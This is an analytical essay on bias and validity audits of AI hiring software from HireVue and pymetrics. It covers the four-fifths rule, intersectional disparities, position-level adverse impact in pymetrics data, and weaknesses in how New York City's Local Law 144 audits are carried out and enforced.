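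Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors. He told HR Brew that the pymetrics and HireVue reports were the product of "a consulting gig", not audits. In his view, a real audit needs independent standards, certified practitioners and "no feedback loop" to the company. Both projects fail that test, since ORCAA planned improvements with HireVue and the Northeastern work plan called for suggestions. Still, the feedback had some value, because the ORCAA audit led HireVue to discover the ethnic gap in human scoring. Carrier's point is a better reason not to call such work an audit than a reason not to do it.

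In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler focused on auditors' financial dependence on their clients. An auditing firm has to keep winning clients, and may lose business if it becomes known for harsh findings. He noted that the more thorough of the two audits came from academics with other income, and the less thorough one from a company that depended on audit fees. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the auditors differed in their methods and expertise. But HireVue said in its press release that it and ORCAA would continue to collaborate. Engler thought an auditor should have no other financial relationship with the company, and should receive its fee before delivering the results.

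The Northeastern contract meets those standards fairly well. Pymetrics could not make payment depend on a good result, rewrite the report or suppress it. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, was stricter. She told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before release.

The contract did much less to protect against the client's influence over scope. Its work plan defined fairness entirely by the four-fifths rule, and it allowed the team to use the company's data only for "validating the model methodology" as the plan set out. Wilson and colleagues argued that auditors need a company to state its criteria in advance, because otherwise they have nothing definite to test. That is reasonable, but it lets the company decide which of its claims the public learns about. The auditors also hoped their work would encourage other companies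 to volunteer, which gave them a reason besides the fee to keep the process acceptable to clients.

Contract terms cannot affect which companies seek an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, and the company would then have "lost plausible deniability". Companies that expect to pass have less to fear, so voluntary audits probably make the industry look better than it is, even if every auditor is honest. A legal requirement, such as the one New York City was then considering for hiring software, would also cover companies that avoid audits for fear of the results.

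## What a passing result leaves out

A coin toss would satisfy the four-fifths rule, and neither audit could have told an employer whether the software chose better than that.

### Validity

Later in 2021, Schellmann and Wall tried two interview tools. One of them, myInterview, rated Schellmann a 73% match for the job after she read answers aloud in German. One candidate can't establish an error rate, but a tool that gives a good score to an answer it cannot interpret is measuring something other than the answer's content, and it could do that equally for men and women of every race.

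The industrial-organizational psychologist Richard Landers did a separate audit of validity for HireVue, finishing in October 2020, two months before the date on ORCAA's report. According to HireVue's *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020), Landers spent 18 hours in meetings and reading company documents, and took the assessments as an applicant would. He concluded that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards" and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach. HireVue supplied the evidence and commented on a draft, and Landers warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as what he had been given.

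His detailed findings are more mixed than his verdict. HireVue's video scores were fairly stable. Across 181,610 assessments with data from two points in time, the two scores had an average correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But HireVue trained its models to reproduce human raters' scores, and the raters' agreement with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the competency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Landers thought this a bit low, since research on structured interviews reports a median reliability of 0.84, though he allowed that the figures might not be comparable.

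HireVue also had evidence that its scores were related to what happened after hiring. Across 20 studies with 83,569 people, the scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and turnover. If that is right, they account for about 22% of the variation in those outcomes, which would be useful to an employer. But HireVue had labeled the outcomes only briefly, and Landers wanted to know what they consisted of. In another study, cosmetics sales staff sold more per customer on average after their employer started using HireVue's product, but the economy was also improving.

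The evidence for the games was uneven. HireVue had no reliability figures for its emotional intelligence games, and had never compared Pulse, a game meant to measure impulse control, with an existing test of that trait. The "emotional stability" score from its personality game correlated more strongly with extraversion on an established questionnaire than with emotional stability. A game could pass every fairness check in ORCAA's report and still give applicants scores labeled as the wrong trait.

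### Black women, and other definitions of fairness

Kim objected that a tool can be fair on average to women and to Black applicants and still treat Black women badly. In this invented example, 100 people from each of four groups apply.

| Applicants who pass | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
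| Both races | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 210 of 400 |

The tool selects 55% of men and 50% of women, so the impact ratio is 0.91. It also selects 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, which gives the same ratio. An audit that checked sex and race only separately would pass this tool comfortably. But the tool selects 40% of Black women, compared with 60% of applicants in the most selected groups, a ratio of 0.67. With 100 people in each of two groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

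Adding more groups would not settle what counts as fair, because the four-fifths rule reflects only one idea of fairness, that groups should pass at similar rates. Another is that people who can do the job should have the same chance of passing, regardless of group. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would do the job well. A test that passed exactly those people would make no mistakes, but its impact ratio would be 0.67, below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

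To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have to pass eight people from group B who can't do the job, or reject ten from group A who can. The two ideas conflict whenever the groups differ in how many capable people apply. Title VII's job-relatedness defence covers such cases, but in practice nobody knows who would do well. Employers rely on substitutes such as supervisors' ratings, which may be biased, so a poor ratio could reflect a difference in the applicants or a flaw in the measure.

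### Four million applications

The best evidence on how pymetrics' models treated real applicants comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had the same limited right to review the paper before publication that it had under its contract with Northeastern.

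Pooled across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a passing ratio of 0.90. The paper's tables also give a ratio of 0.84, from a calculation across positions, which passes too. Researchers from pymetrics had published their own pooled analysis and likewise found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that pooling positions was the wrong method because the federal Guidelines apply to each job. In their example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have identical overall rates for men and women. They therefore analyzed each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For each group, they included positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

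| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications going to those positions (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

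The correction accounts for the number of tests. If none of the 772 positions had a real gap between Black applicants and the most selected group, about 39 would still look significant at the usual 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the results from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance. The threshold for the first result is 5% divided by 772, the threshold for the second is twice that, and so on. The procedure counts as significant every result down to the last one that meets its threshold, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among them to at most 5%.

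The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82 of the 772, or 10.62%. The uncorrected number still matters because the EEOC could investigate a single employer over a single job, and would have no reason to correct for the other 771.

The 82 positions drew 39,986 applications from Black candidates, 25.87% of all the applications they submitted. The share is this large partly because a gap is easier to establish when many people apply. Had pymetrics recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320. Pooling positions by occupation hid almost all of this, since the combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

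The paper also reports results for the groups that the 2020 audit left out. By sex alone, pymetrics' models had adverse impact against women at only 1.75% of positions. But 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. These figures are higher partly because each group is now compared with whichever of many small groups had the highest pass rate. In the pooled data, Black women passed slightly more often than Black men. The disparity is mainly racial, and these models do not show the pattern in the invented example above.

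About 60% of applicants gave no race, in some cases because the employer had not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted adverse impact. Their count of affected applications is very likely too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race differ from those who didn't. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave no country, so US law would not govern many of these jobs. Adverse impact also doesn't prove illegality, and the researchers had no data on whether the models chose good employees.

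This is consistent with the Northeastern audit, which concerned tests before release on pymetrics' own group of past players. A model can have a ratio of 0.85 on that group and 0.75 among applicants for one warehouse job, if the applicants play the games differently. The annual retesting that pymetrics described to the auditors may have caught some of the 82 cases, but only after the model had scored the applicants whose results revealed the problem. The pymetrics data support Landers' earlier recommendation that HireVue study adverse impact among each customer's own applicants.

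### Rejected everywhere

Auditing one model at a time also misses the effect on applicants whom the same vendor's software assesses repeatedly. Pymetrics stored a person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. It used 42 of its models at more than one company, so someone who applied to two employers could receive the same judgment for both applications.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If four tools each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, pymetrics' average, all four would reject about 3% of people. The researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly below what they observed.

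The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample against 495 models to see whether the unlucky applicants could have done better elsewhere. All 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated people applying more widely among jobs related to their own choices. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

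For comparison, the study used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections were close to independent. The economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. This weakens the comparison, because real applicants differ in ability and several good judges would tend to reject the same weak ones. Without a measure of applicants' quality, the study can't distinguish justified agreement from a shared mistake.

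### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must include impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so it covers groups such as Black women. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

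For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They pointed out that a missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. They also suspected that employers were withholding bad results, since a lawyer might consider breaking this law safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed the 116 audits they found after hundreds of hours of searching. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

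Some audits did publish bad results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, and none of these came from sex alone. In the earlier sample, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit report can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%.

The law allows an auditor to combine data from several employers and several kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington repeated results from the same analyses. For tools that produce scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median, even if the employer uses a different cutoff. The auditor may use test data when there is too little real data. One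 audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results were not evidence about the tool.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 Black applicants pass, the group with the highest pass rate passes at 55%, and another 40 applicants gave no race. The reported ratio of the two rates is 0.91. If all 40 were Black and failed, the true pass rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 140 and the ratio 0.65. If all 40 were Black and passed, the ratio would be 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the people who answered, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a figure that employers publish without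 a range.

Most of Bommasani and colleagues' ten recommendations follow from these problems. Auditors should explain how they combined data, measure gaps at all possible cutoffs, report the effect of missing answers, and cover traits such as age and disability. They should have more access to the system and follow clear rules on when to declare a pass. Employers should say who is responsible for acting on the results, use a standard format, and keep old audits online. The city should hold all the audits in one public place and penalize employers that don't file them. Bommasani and colleagues would also add position-level analysis, which the city's guidance does not mention. The worked example in that guidance appears to merge data from all the employers.

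In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

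The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In October 2026 Levine was stressing the enforcement of existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In *Don't Try This in New York City*, an alert from November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If enforcement does become stricter, it would produce more audits of the present kind, with the same pooling and gaps, unless the city changes its rules.

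### The defence of the four-fifths rule

Vendors have a good reason to test for compliance with the four-fifths rule, because regulators proposed it and a company that measured itself by its own standard would face more suspicion. But a vendor that appeals to the regulators' standard should apply it as they wrote it, job by job, and pymetrics' published analysis did not do so.

Vendors can also point out that many ordinary hiring practices fail the rule. For example, if two groups' average scores on a written test differ by half a standard deviation, a cutoff that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group passes about 31% of the other group, for a ratio of 0.62. An employer that replaced this test with a model with a ratio of 0.85 would have reduced the disparity, even if the model was no better at finding good workers.

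That defence depends on what the employer did before. The experiment with invented applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, but this can't be compared with pymetrics' 10.62%, because the experiment used equally good résumés, while pymetrics scored real people who differed. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how the same applicants would have fared under another method. An auditor could supply some by calculating the impact ratio for both the employer's previous method and the new tool, which neither audit in 2020 did.
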